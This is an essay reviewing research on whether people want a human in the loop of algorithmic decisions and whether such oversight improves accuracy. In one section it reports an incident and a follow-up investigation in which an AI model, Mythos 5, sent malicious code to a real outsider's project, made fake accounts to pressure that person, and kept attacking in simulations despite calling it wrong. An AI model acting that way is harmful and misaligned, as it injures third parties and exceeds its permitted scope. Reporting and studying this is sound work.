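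As with the medical conjoint experiments, these comparisons depend on the ranges the researchers picked. One way around this is to ask how much accuracy people would give up for the official. The 19 extra points of accuracy were worth 18 points of probability, so the official's share of the decision was worth roughly

4 ÷ (18 ÷ 19) ≈ 4 points of accuracy.

By this estimate, people would be about equally happy with an algorithm that is right 95% of the time and leaves most of the decision to an official, and one that is right 99% of the time and decides alone. They would therefore accept five times as many mistakes from the algorithm to have a human make most of the decision.

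*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* (König and colleagues, 2022) measures similar trade-offs for other safeguards. More than 3,000 Germans chose between algorithms that predict burglaries or skin cancer, or chose no algorithm. The algorithms differed in cost, in how many of every 100 burglaries or cancers they detected, in whether citizens had a say in the design, and in whether anyone outside the software company could inspect them. The experiments didn't vary human involvement in the decisions, so they are only indirect evidence of demand for a human in the loop.

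The table converts the effects of the safeguards into accuracy or detection where the studies allow it. The conversions for the study by Horvath and colleagues use rounded figures and assume that each point of accuracy is worth the same.

| Study | Decision | Safeguard | Effect of the safeguard | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | Work visas | Official makes 75% of the decision, not none | +4 points | 4 points of accuracy |
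| Horvath and colleagues | Parking, little discretion | Same | +3 points | 4 points of accuracy |
| Horvath and colleagues | Parking, much discretion | Same | +1 point | 2 points of accuracy |
| Horvath and colleagues | Work visas | Applicants can appeal | +9 points | 10 points of accuracy |
| Horvath and colleagues | Parking, little discretion | Same | +11 points | 14 points of accuracy |
| Horvath and colleagues | Parking, much discretion | Same | +12 points | 21 points of accuracy |
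| König and colleagues | Algorithms that detect 5–15% of cases | Someone outside the company can inspect the algorithm | More likely to be chosen | 4 points of detection |
| König and colleagues | Algorithms that detect 85–95% of cases | Same | More likely to be chosen | Over 6 points of detection |

König and colleagues conclude that people readily give up safeguards for small gains in effectiveness, but the gains are small only in percentage points. An algorithm that detects 9 burglaries in 100 instead of 5 detects almost twice as many, and one that finds 91 cancers in 100 instead of 85 misses 9 instead of 15. People who want at least that much in return for giving up inspection do seem to value it. Participants also received no information about false alarms, so they could not object that an algorithm might catch more burglars by sending police to far more streets where no burglary would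 occur.

How much people value having a human involved depends heavily on the decision. When Bracic and colleagues asked Americans about a rash, having a clinician present added 18.4 percentage points to the probability of choosing a visit, several times the effect of an official in any of the permit systems. The difference may partly reflect the stakes, since a misdiagnosis can do more harm than a wrongly refused parking permit. A clinician being present is also much easier to picture than an official who makes 75% of a decision, and the vaguer description may have weakened the effect in the permit experiment.

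Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, found more support for human involvement in government decisions. Each of 1,213 US adults evaluated five proposals to use an algorithm in a government programme, and the proposals varied in nine features. People found a proposal more acceptable if it included human involvement, an explanation of decisions, proper notice or the option of a hearing. Accuracy mattered most to judgements of efficiency, while the policy area mattered most to judgements of fairness and acceptability. This suggests that results may differ between studies because people choosing between two permit systems think mainly about which works better, while people rating whether a proposal is acceptable think more about how it treats people.

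A study's wording can also affect how strong the demand for human involvement appears. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) points out in *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children’s Social Care* that one medical conjoint experiment found accuracy the most important feature, while another found that human involvement and explanations mattered more. The second experiment described accuracy only in words, such as "somewhat better" than a doctor, which may have made accuracy seem less important.

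Bogiatzis-Gibbons planned an experiment with 2,211 UK adults on programs that help social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse to pursue. In some versions the program only makes a recommendation, and in others it makes a preliminary decision that the social worker must override. The design also separates the two kinds of mistake, missing a child in danger and investigating a safe family. The registration, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (2025), lists no results.

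### Why people want a human

The most obvious reason to want a human is to catch the machine's mistakes, and even a less accurate human could help. Suppose an AI misses 5 tumours in 100 and a radiologist misses 10. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same tumour once in 200 (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). The 81% who wanted both a machine and a human in the Quinnipiac poll may simply have wanted the most accurate reading. But two readers can also raise more false alarms, and overseers do not always catch errors in practice.

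But a wish to catch errors can't easily explain people's choices in the permit experiment. If that was why they wanted an official involved, they should have valued the official more when the algorithm was wrong one time in five than when it was wrong one time in a hundred. Horvath and colleagues expected this but found little sign of it. People's preference for an accurate algorithm was about as strong when the official made most of the decision as when the official made none of it.

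People may also want someone who can show mercy or make an exception. For example, a parole board could have considered Calvin Alexander's near-blindness and good conduct. If so, people should want human involvement most when a decision depends on personal circumstances. Yet in the permit experiment, the official added least when permits depended on need and caring responsibilities. In that case, people slightly preferred giving the official a 25% share rather than a larger one, although the evidence for any preference is weak.

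One possible explanation is that an official who can make an exception for a struggling carer can also make one for a friend. Applicants may therefore prefer a human if they expect to benefit from discretion, and the algorithm if they expect others to benefit. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they would qualify for a permit because of need, so the experiment can't test this explanation.

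A third reason people want a human in the loop is that they want to be heard, which matters a great deal for procedural fairness. This fits the value participants placed on appeals in the permit experiment, and on hearings and notice in Haim and Yogev's experiment. A right to appeal made no detectable difference in Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan's UK study of welfare claims, perhaps because participants in that study, unlike those in the permit experiment, didn't compare systems with and without appeals.

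Some people also prefer dealing with a person. Before the permit experiment, participants said whether they would rather handle this kind of business through an app or with an administrator. Those who preferred an administrator chose visa systems 47% of the time when the algorithm decided alone and 54% of the time when the official made most of the decision. The web version of *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that 47% of Americans in the Pew survey expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while only 10% expected AI to improve it. These people would get little from a human who approves the AI's decisions but never talks to them.

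People can also care more about their own control than about having another human in charge. Schaap and Bosse (2025, *Beyond algorithm aversion*) ran three experiments with 841 people, varying how much say participants kept over financial and romantic decisions and how good the results would be. Participants considered both, and weighted them differently for money than for dating. There was little evidence that they disliked algorithms by default. But defendants and welfare claimants can't keep the decision for themselves, so for them another human may be the next best option.

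### Who answers for the harm?

The last major reason is that people want someone to be answerable if things go wrong. We normally hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns from experience may do something that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and punishing the machine would be pointless. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004.

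A common reply is that the law can fill the gap by making someone pay regardless of fault, as it often does with defective products. This compensates the victim. It also gives companies a reason to make their machines safer, which a search for a guilty individual may not. But it may not satisfy people who want to know who did wrong.

Putting a human in the loop can fill the gap only if that person meets the same two conditions, foresight and control. An official who signs rulings without knowing how the program reached them cannot foresee its mistakes or do much to prevent them. It is therefore unfair to blame the official for those mistakes, even though the signature gives people someone to blame.

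Experiments suggest that when a human and a machine share control and both make mistakes, people blame the human more. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described fatal crashes in which either the human or the machine drove a car and the other could step in. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When the one driving made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, they blamed the human more than the machine.

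Something similar seems to happen in medicine. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had people act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a cancer. They were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had spotted the problem. If the AI had missed it too, the radiologist was not clearly better off than one who had used no AI. The jurors only judged radiologists who were wrong, but the result gives doctors a reason to follow an AI's warning even when they disagree with it.

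In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made fatal errors. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, partly because the autopilot normally did it.

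A later case fits the argument. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Investigators criticised her inattention, but also Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

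Elish chose cases like these to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. The humans also deserved some blame. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, but few people can stay alert through hours of watching a car that usually drives well. If the public demands a human in the loop so that someone will answer for mistakes, that person may take the blame while the people who designed the system get off lightly.

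### Legal duties of human oversight

European law has included a version of this demand for decades. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

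If any human signature meant that a decision was not "solely" automated, a company could escape Article 22 by hiring someone to click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to lend.

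Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used in policing, courts, welfare and medical devices, but the Act doesn't apply to military AI. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias. These requirements are close to meaningful human control, but they don't generally include human approval of each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough.

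Under the original Act, most of these duties would apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and welfare, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The United States has no general equivalent, but several states have rules for particular decisions. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. An insurer can still let a program approve claims alone. The rule requires human review where a mistake would hurt the patient most, although a human who reviews only refusals won't notice if the program approves harmful treatment.

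California's privacy regulator also adopted rules in 2025 on automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Businesses must follow them from January 2027. Under these rules, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the program's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that provided for appeals with human review where technically feasible, but its legislature postponed the law in 2025.

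Some newer state laws take other approaches. Illinois has banned AI-generated scores in teacher evaluations, and Connecticut now requires disclosures from employers who use AI to help with hiring, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter August 2026* (2026).

### Did public opinion produce these rules?

The polls and the laws both favour keeping a human in the loop, but there is little evidence that one led to the other. The European rules are much older than the AI polls of the 2020s, so they can't have been a response to them. In 1978, France banned court decisions that judged a person's behaviour on the basis of an automated profile, and a 1995 EU directive already contained a forerunner of Article 22. California's rule on insurers also took effect more than a year before the Pew survey found that fewer Americans would accept AI deciding insurance claims than any other use of AI in health care.

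Lawmakers and the public may share the same concerns. The safeguards in Article 22 closely resemble the features that made government algorithms more acceptable in Haim and Yogev's experiment, including human involvement and a chance to be heard. This is some evidence that people would welcome such rules, although the participants were American and Article 22 protects Europeans.

Governments also loosen these rules when they see a benefit. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits fully automated decisions in more cases than the UK's earlier version of Article 22 did, as long as people can ask for human intervention afterwards. The permit experiment suggests that many UK residents would accept this for routine decisions, since they valued being able to appeal more than having an official involved in the original decision.

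Surveys may matter more in the United States, where lawmakers are still writing many of the rules. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. But more people wanted no AI in parole decisions than wanted AI to assist with them, so a law that matched their answers would do more than require human review. Of the state laws described here, only the Illinois ban on AI scores for teachers goes beyond requiring human review.

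## Do people's attitudes follow how reliable the machine is?

A rule that requires a human in the loop leads to worse decisions wherever the machine would decide better alone. People who support such a rule may accept this, or they may not know about it. To find out, researchers need to measure whether people's preferences change when they learn how accurate a machine is, whether their beliefs about its accuracy match its record, and whether they prefer the human or the machine when both are equally accurate. People can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, someone who always wants the safer car will choose the wrong one if they are mistaken about which car is safer.

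### When people notice a better record

Most people chose HealthComp over Dr. Jones when its success rate was 95% and his was 75%, but the higher rate made no detectable difference to people who rated only one of them. Among 1,000 child patients, a 75% success rate means 250 failures and a 95% rate means 50, so the better record would spare 200 children. That difference is obvious when the two rates appear side by side. Either rate sounds good alone, and nothing prompts people to convert it into a number of children.

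The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered more for the intact dictionary, because a torn cover is easy to judge but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. People who saw both offered more for the bigger one. People who read about HealthComp could compare its success rate with the average doctor's, so this may not be the whole explanation.

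Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern with a different question. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The researchers varied the AI's task, such as allocating vaccines, by how much was at stake and how scarce the resource was. Among 112 people who saw every version, high stakes moved answers towards accuracy (d = 0.12). Among 1,344 people who saw only one version, the effect was half as large (d = 0.06). The samples came from different sources, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference.

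### What people trade for accuracy

Participants in these studies wanted explanations too. On a 5-point scale, the median rating for the importance of being able to explain an AI that reviews parole was 5. A separate group of 261 people rated the importance of explanations for AI systems with accuracy between 60% and 90%, and the average was at least 3.72 at every accuracy level. But when people had to choose between explanations and accuracy, they leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high.

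The lean was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider. That is surprisingly little, given that the alternative was an AI that was "not at all accurate" and therefore useless. Many participants may have used the slider to say that both qualities matter.

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* (2021), two British citizens' juries, which had time to discuss the question, valued explanations less in healthcare than elsewhere. One reason jurors wanted explanations was that people could learn from them and improve their prospects. This helps a rejected job applicant more than a patient with a suspected stroke, who mostly needs the right diagnosis.

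*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on how people weigh different kinds of mistakes. In its conjoint experiment, run from May to July 2022, before chatbots spread, 9,030 Americans chose between decision makers for either bail or bank loans. Some saw two humans, some two algorithms, and some one of each. Participants saw three figures for each decision maker: the share of released defendants who committed crimes (or of borrowers who defaulted), the share of low-risk white people wrongly jailed or refused a loan, and the same share for minorities. The difference between the last two figures measured unfairness. The table shows how many percentage points one additional percentage point of each took off the chance of being chosen.

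| One more percentage point of | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes or defaults | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Wrong decisions against white people | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Wrong decisions against minorities | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Difference between the two groups | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Participants responded to performance, and they weighed the figures in much the same way for humans and algorithms. Unfairness mattered least to them, and removing a 20-point difference between the groups was worth about as much as reducing both groups' error rates by 3 points. Yet when Bansak and Paulson asked people directly about their priorities, more named equal error rates than low error rates as the most important goal (26% against 20% for bail decisions).

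Bansak and Paulson's results don't show that people care more about crime than about jailing harmless defendants, although they conclude that people put efficiency first, by which they mainly mean low crime and few defaults. Their design splits wrongful decisions into two figures, one for each group. In the bail study, cutting both figures by one percentage point was worth 1.4 points (0.6 + 0.8), more than cutting crime by one percentage point.

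A percentage point also mattered about four times as much for loans as for bail, probably mainly because the loan figures covered a narrower range. Default figures ran from 0% to 10%, while crime figures ran from 10% to 50%. Going from the best figure to the worst lowered a decision maker's chances by about 44 points for bail (40 × 1.1) and about 43 for loans (10 × 4.3). The other rows match nearly as well. People seem to have judged each figure by how it compared with the others they saw rather than by how much harm it represented.

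In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) found that support for algorithms designed to affect different groups equally also fell sharply as these algorithms became less accurate than the alternative. People gave equality more weight when the alternative produced very unequal results. Democrats tended to favour equal impact and Republicans accuracy, so informed people can make different choices from the same accuracy figures.

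### Changing minds without changing the machine

Outside experiments, people rarely see error rates. They hear about individual cases, and they trust the decision maker more when a case turns out well. In *Artificial fairness?* (2021), 642 people read about a police decision, made by a human or an algorithm, that turned out well or badly. Good outcomes raised trust in both. For decisions about an individual, people trusted the human and the algorithm about equally. For decisions about an area, they trusted an algorithm that succeeded (−0.19 on a standardised scale) less than a human who failed (−0.04).

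A single success is weak evidence of reliability. A decision maker who is right 95% of the time succeeds only about 1.3 times as often as one who is right 75% of the time (0.95 ÷ 0.75). A failure is more informative, because the weaker decision maker fails five times as often (0.25 ÷ 0.05). People therefore have reason to lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but they are wrong if they don't judge a human's mistakes the same way.

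Researchers have also tried to make people less averse to algorithms. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effects from 32 experiments and found a small average reduction in aversion (0.23, on a scale much like Cohen's d). Changes to the setting in which people interact with the algorithm worked best, with a medium average reduction of 0.55.

The changes that Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing its task as more objective. The number of people who found it useful is some indirect evidence of its quality, but the description of its task is not, because it doesn't affect how many mistakes the algorithm makes. A hospital could use either method to promote a bad algorithm. To show that an intervention improves people's judgement, researchers would need to test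 it on both good and poor algorithms, and find that people became more willing to use the good ones but not the poor ones.

### Driverless cars: belief and record

Driverless cars are a good test of whether beliefs match performance, because their crash record is public and pollsters regularly ask about them. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than the researchers estimated for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. They also had 96% fewer intersection crashes with other vehicles in which any injury was reported.

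Many people who live where these cars operate still doubt that they are safe. In Los Angeles, one of the cities in the comparison, most of the 1,280 county residents surveyed between February and May 2026 were sceptical of driverless taxis' safety (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Only 5% had recently used one, so most people's opinions must be based on something other than riding in one.

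The crash record has its own limits. Waymo employees did the analysis, although the crashes came from reports that US regulators require. Many minor crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. The results also cover only one company in a few cities with mostly mild weather, so they can't show how its cars would perform in a Scottish winter or how safe a competitor's cars are.

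Deaths are too rare for a comparison over 56.7 million miles. Americans had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, or 0.7 over that distance. A fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below that average. Average human drivers would have three deaths over 240 million miles, and the chance of none when three are expected is about 5%. Waymo's cars have driven much further since January 2025, but someone who worries mainly about being killed could reasonably have found the published record inconclusive.

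The surveys don't measure how accurate people's beliefs are very well either. To do that, pollsters would have to ask how many injuries per million miles people expect from driverless cars and from human drivers. Most ask about comfort or support instead, which can differ from beliefs about safety. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners are uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe that they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Some may expect to feel comfortable once the cars are that safe, while others may expect to feel uneasy without a driver however safe the car is.

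Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that they fear job losses most. A better crash record would not ease that fear, and might worsen it by helping the cars spread. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

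*More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) suggests that Americans may be warming to robotaxis, though many aren't ready to hand over the driving. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo got worse in 2026, while more of them would consider using it. People can dislike a company and still want to use its service, so acceptance can appear to rise or fall depending on which attitude is measured.

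### What remains when the figures are equal

Bansak and Paulson's participants chose between a human and an algorithm that performed equally well on average. They still preferred the human, by 7.6 percentage points for bail and 4.3 for loans. This preference was modest compared with the effect of the performance figures. It was larger among Republicans (12.7 points for bail) than among Democrats (4.5).

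Bansak and Paulson estimate that an algorithm would need a crime rate 8 percentage points lower than a judge's to be chosen as often. That estimate may be about double what it should be. A 7.6-point gap means the judge was chosen 53.8% of the time and the algorithm 46.2%. Every choice the algorithm gains is one the judge loses, so the algorithm needs only 3.8 more points to draw level. Lowering the crime rate by one percentage point raised the share of choices by 1.1 points, so a crime rate 3 or 4 percentage points lower than the judge's should be enough.

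Even this small preference may come from beliefs about who performs better rather than a preference for humans as such. After making their choices, participants said whether judges or algorithms do better in the real world. About a third thought algorithms were both fairer and better at keeping crime low, and these people chose the algorithm 56% of the time. About 40% thought the same of judges, and they chose the judge 63% of the time. Both groups saw the same figures, so many people probably didn't fully believe them and relied on their existing opinions. Some may instead have adjusted their opinion of real judges to fit the choices they had just made.

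Other experiments suggest that attitudes depend on more than accuracy. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants expected an algorithm and an official to be about equally accurate but still found the algorithm less fair. Most people wanted a human to pilot a drone when a machine was equally likely to hit civilians, though a moderate safety advantage for the machine changed most people's minds. The results may again differ because of the question asked, since people who compare performance figures have little reason to think about fairness.

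### Reliable at what?

All of this assumes we can tell how reliable a decision maker is. For some moral decisions that is fairly easy, as when a biopsy can show whether a program was right about a tumour. Surgery is harder to judge, because a child who dies in an operation might also have died without it. In bail and parole decisions, nobody learns what a person kept in jail would have done if free.

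Even with perfect records, a single accuracy figure doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a program makes. Suppose two bail programs each make 100 mistakes per 1,000 defendants. One wrongly jails 80 people and releases 20 who commit crimes, while the other wrongly jails 20 and releases 80 who commit crimes. The programs are equally accurate, but a defendant and a shopkeeper could have good reasons to disagree about which is better.

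Fairness raises a further problem, which became famous in 2016 when ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The program had rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. These claims can both be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. For example, imagine two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 future reoffenders in the first and 300 in the second. If a program flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend, then it wrongly flags 40% of the non-reoffenders in the first group but only about 17% in the second.

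| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who wouldn't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no program can equalise the reoffending rate among flagged people, the false positive rate and the false negative rate all at once unless it predicts perfectly. Better data can't settle which of these measures matters more, so people who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether the program is reliable.

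Other decisions have no outcome that could show whether they were right. A program might predict exactly how many years each patient would gain from a donor kidney, but that doesn't settle whether the kidney should go to the patient who would gain the most or to the one who has waited longest. Researchers could measure how often the program agrees with a transplant committee, but that would count every disagreement as the program's error, even if the program was right.

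### Good moral answers and bad conduct

People sometimes judge an AI's moral competence by its answers. They rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of philosophy students, for instance. But an AI that acts on its own could give excellent answers and still behave badly. For example, in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure this person into accepting the code. No harm resulted.

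That October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of replaying the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, software regularly replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

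With about four such edits, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked every time, even with 16 edits. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Its written reasoning often contained poor arguments that the target was simulated. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding tools as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although many human programmers use such tools.

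In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Rates for the seven other models ranged from 0% to 32%. Newer Anthropic models did so rarely or never, but they also suspected an alignment test more often, so their improvement may be smaller than it looks.

These results concern cybersecurity tasks with some safeguards switched off, and Järviniemi and colleagues had to rely heavily on the models' own written reasoning. They show that asking a model whether an action is wrong is a poor way to find out whether it will take that action, but not how often an AI in a hospital would act against its stated principles. A hospital that wanted to let an AI manage its waiting lists would have to observe what the AI does with simulated patients when it has a target to meet. This matters less for a program like TIGER, which only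 produces a score.

### Is it a mistake to prefer the human?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) call it an error to avoid a forecasting algorithm after seeing its mistakes. That is hard to dispute in their experiments, because people who avoided the model lost money and gained nothing they cared about. The same argument applies to medicine if patients mainly want to survive. A parent who picks a surgeon with 250 failures per 1,000 over a machine with 50 makes the child's death five times as likely, and few parents would defend that choice by saying they prefer dealing with people.

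The opposing view is that people may want more from a decision than accuracy, such as a hearing, someone who has to answer for the result, or respect for the dignity of the person it affects. Critics who call these preferences errors assume that the decision has only one purpose and that the people who measured accuracy identified it correctly.

Acting on a value can still do harm, often to people other than those who hold it. A voter who insists on human judges will probably never stand before one. If the judges wrongly jail more people than a program would, the voter's principle harms those people, and wrongful imprisonment is also an affront to dignity. People who value accountability can still weigh it against other things. Someone could consistently accept 5 additional failures per 1,000 to have an accountable surgeon but refuse to accept 200.

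Some reasons that seem to be about values are partly about reliability. Nussberger and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who uses the term "intellectual debt" for relying on answers that nobody understands. A drug can work well in trials but turn out to interact dangerously with another drug, a danger doctors could have foreseen if they had known how it worked. A person who wants an explanation from a machine with an excellent record may worry about conditions that the record doesn't cover.

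Experiments could help show whether people prefer human decision makers because of their values or because they are mistaken about accuracy. A preference that rests on a mistake should disappear once people believe the true figures. Bansak and Paulson's results suggest that showing people the figures isn't enough. Researchers could pay participants to predict how many of the next 100 decisions the humans and the machine will each get right, and then look only at participants who predict correctly. Any preference for humans that remained in this group would need another explanation.

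If accountability explains why people prefer a human decision maker, that preference should weaken when the human is anonymous and immune from punishment, and people should accept a machine more readily when its maker is liable. Most studies, including the drone experiment, either give the human and the machine the same safeguards or don't mention safeguards, so they can't show whether people would still prefer a human whom nobody could hold responsible.

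Researchers could also show people the consequences of their own ratings. Someone who gave HealthComp a low rating when judging it alone could learn that the doctor would lose 200 more patients per 1,000, and then decide whether to revise the rating. Those who change their minds and stand by the change a month later have probably corrected an oversight. But comparing success rates can mislead, because it draws attention away from things that don't fit in a table, such as getting a hearing or feeling respected. A fair study would describe these things as fully as the failures and include patients and defendants among the participants, since the decisions would affect them.

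## Does a human in the loop make decisions better?

Many people who want a human in the loop expect that person to catch the machine's mistakes, but the person can also overrule the machine's correct decisions. Human review improves decisions only if the mistakes it corrects outnumber, or matter more than, the ones it adds.

### When oversight raises accuracy

Suppose a machine is right in a share a of cases. An official reviews every decision, corrects a share r of the machine's errors and spoils a share q of its right answers. After the review, the share of right decisions is

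a(1 − q) + (1 − a)r

The official adds (1 − a)r right decisions and removes aq, so the review raises accuracy only if

r ÷ q > a ÷ (1 − a)

An official who reviews a machine's decisions can make them less accurate, even if the official overrules wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, and an official corrects 30% of its errors but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the official corrects 30 of the 100 errors and spoils 45 of the 900 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. The official is six times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, but would have to be more than nine times as likely to improve accuracy, because the machine gives nine right answers for every wrong one. The table shows how the same official affects the accuracy of better and worse machines.

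| Accuracy of the machine alone | r ÷ q must exceed | Accuracy with this official |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 75.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 88.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 91.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.4% |

If a machine is 99% accurate and an official corrects 30% of its errors, the official improves overall accuracy only by wrongly changing fewer than about one in 330 of its right answers.

In practice, r and q would probably change as the machine improved. Its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot, and an official who rarely saw one might stop looking for them. The official might also learn to trust the machine and change fewer of its right answers to wrong ones.

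The formula counts every mistake equally, which is often unrealistic. If the official in the example mostly corrects serious errors and mostly spoils trivial decisions, the review could be worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy. The average correction would have to matter more than 1.5 times as much as the average spoiled decision (45 ÷ 30).

### What people do when they can adjust

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people want the power to overrule an algorithm and whether they use it well. In autumn 2021, before chatbots were widely used, 292 people in Switzerland, mostly in their twenties, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and earned more money for more accurate predictions. They could get estimates from a statistical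 model or from another person, and they knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

In the group that couldn't adjust, people chose the algorithm 66% of the time, although the human was equally accurate. The option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points, but it also increased the predictions' average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

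These participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't rubber-stamping. But they were slightly less likely to adjust the least accurate quarter of estimates (60%) than the others (64%), and when they did adjust the least accurate ones, they made smaller changes.

The experiment is good evidence about overseers who have no more information than the model, but an official who has talked to the applicant is in a better position. The worst estimates were for students whose results were surprising given their profiles. Participants had only the nine facts the model had already used, so they couldn't tell which students those would be, and they never learned how their earlier predictions had turned out.

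A much larger body of experiments supports the same conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. People did better with AI than without it (Hedges' g = 0.64, a measure similar to Cohen's d). But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

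The combination of human and AI beat both when humans alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a human lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone were 55% accurate with the reviews, and adding them to the AI lowered its accuracy to 69%. With the birds, people alone were 81% accurate and reached 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

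Matching the better of the human and the machine is a demanding standard, however. A hospital has to decide in advance whether to rely on its doctors or its software, and it may not know which is better.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering only generative AI, the kind that powers chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of those results included the AI's performance alone. In these, the human and AI together again did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The estimate is too imprecise to show that combinations have become worse since 2024, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. But the result gives no sign that better AI has solved the problem.

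### Risk scores in the hands of laypeople

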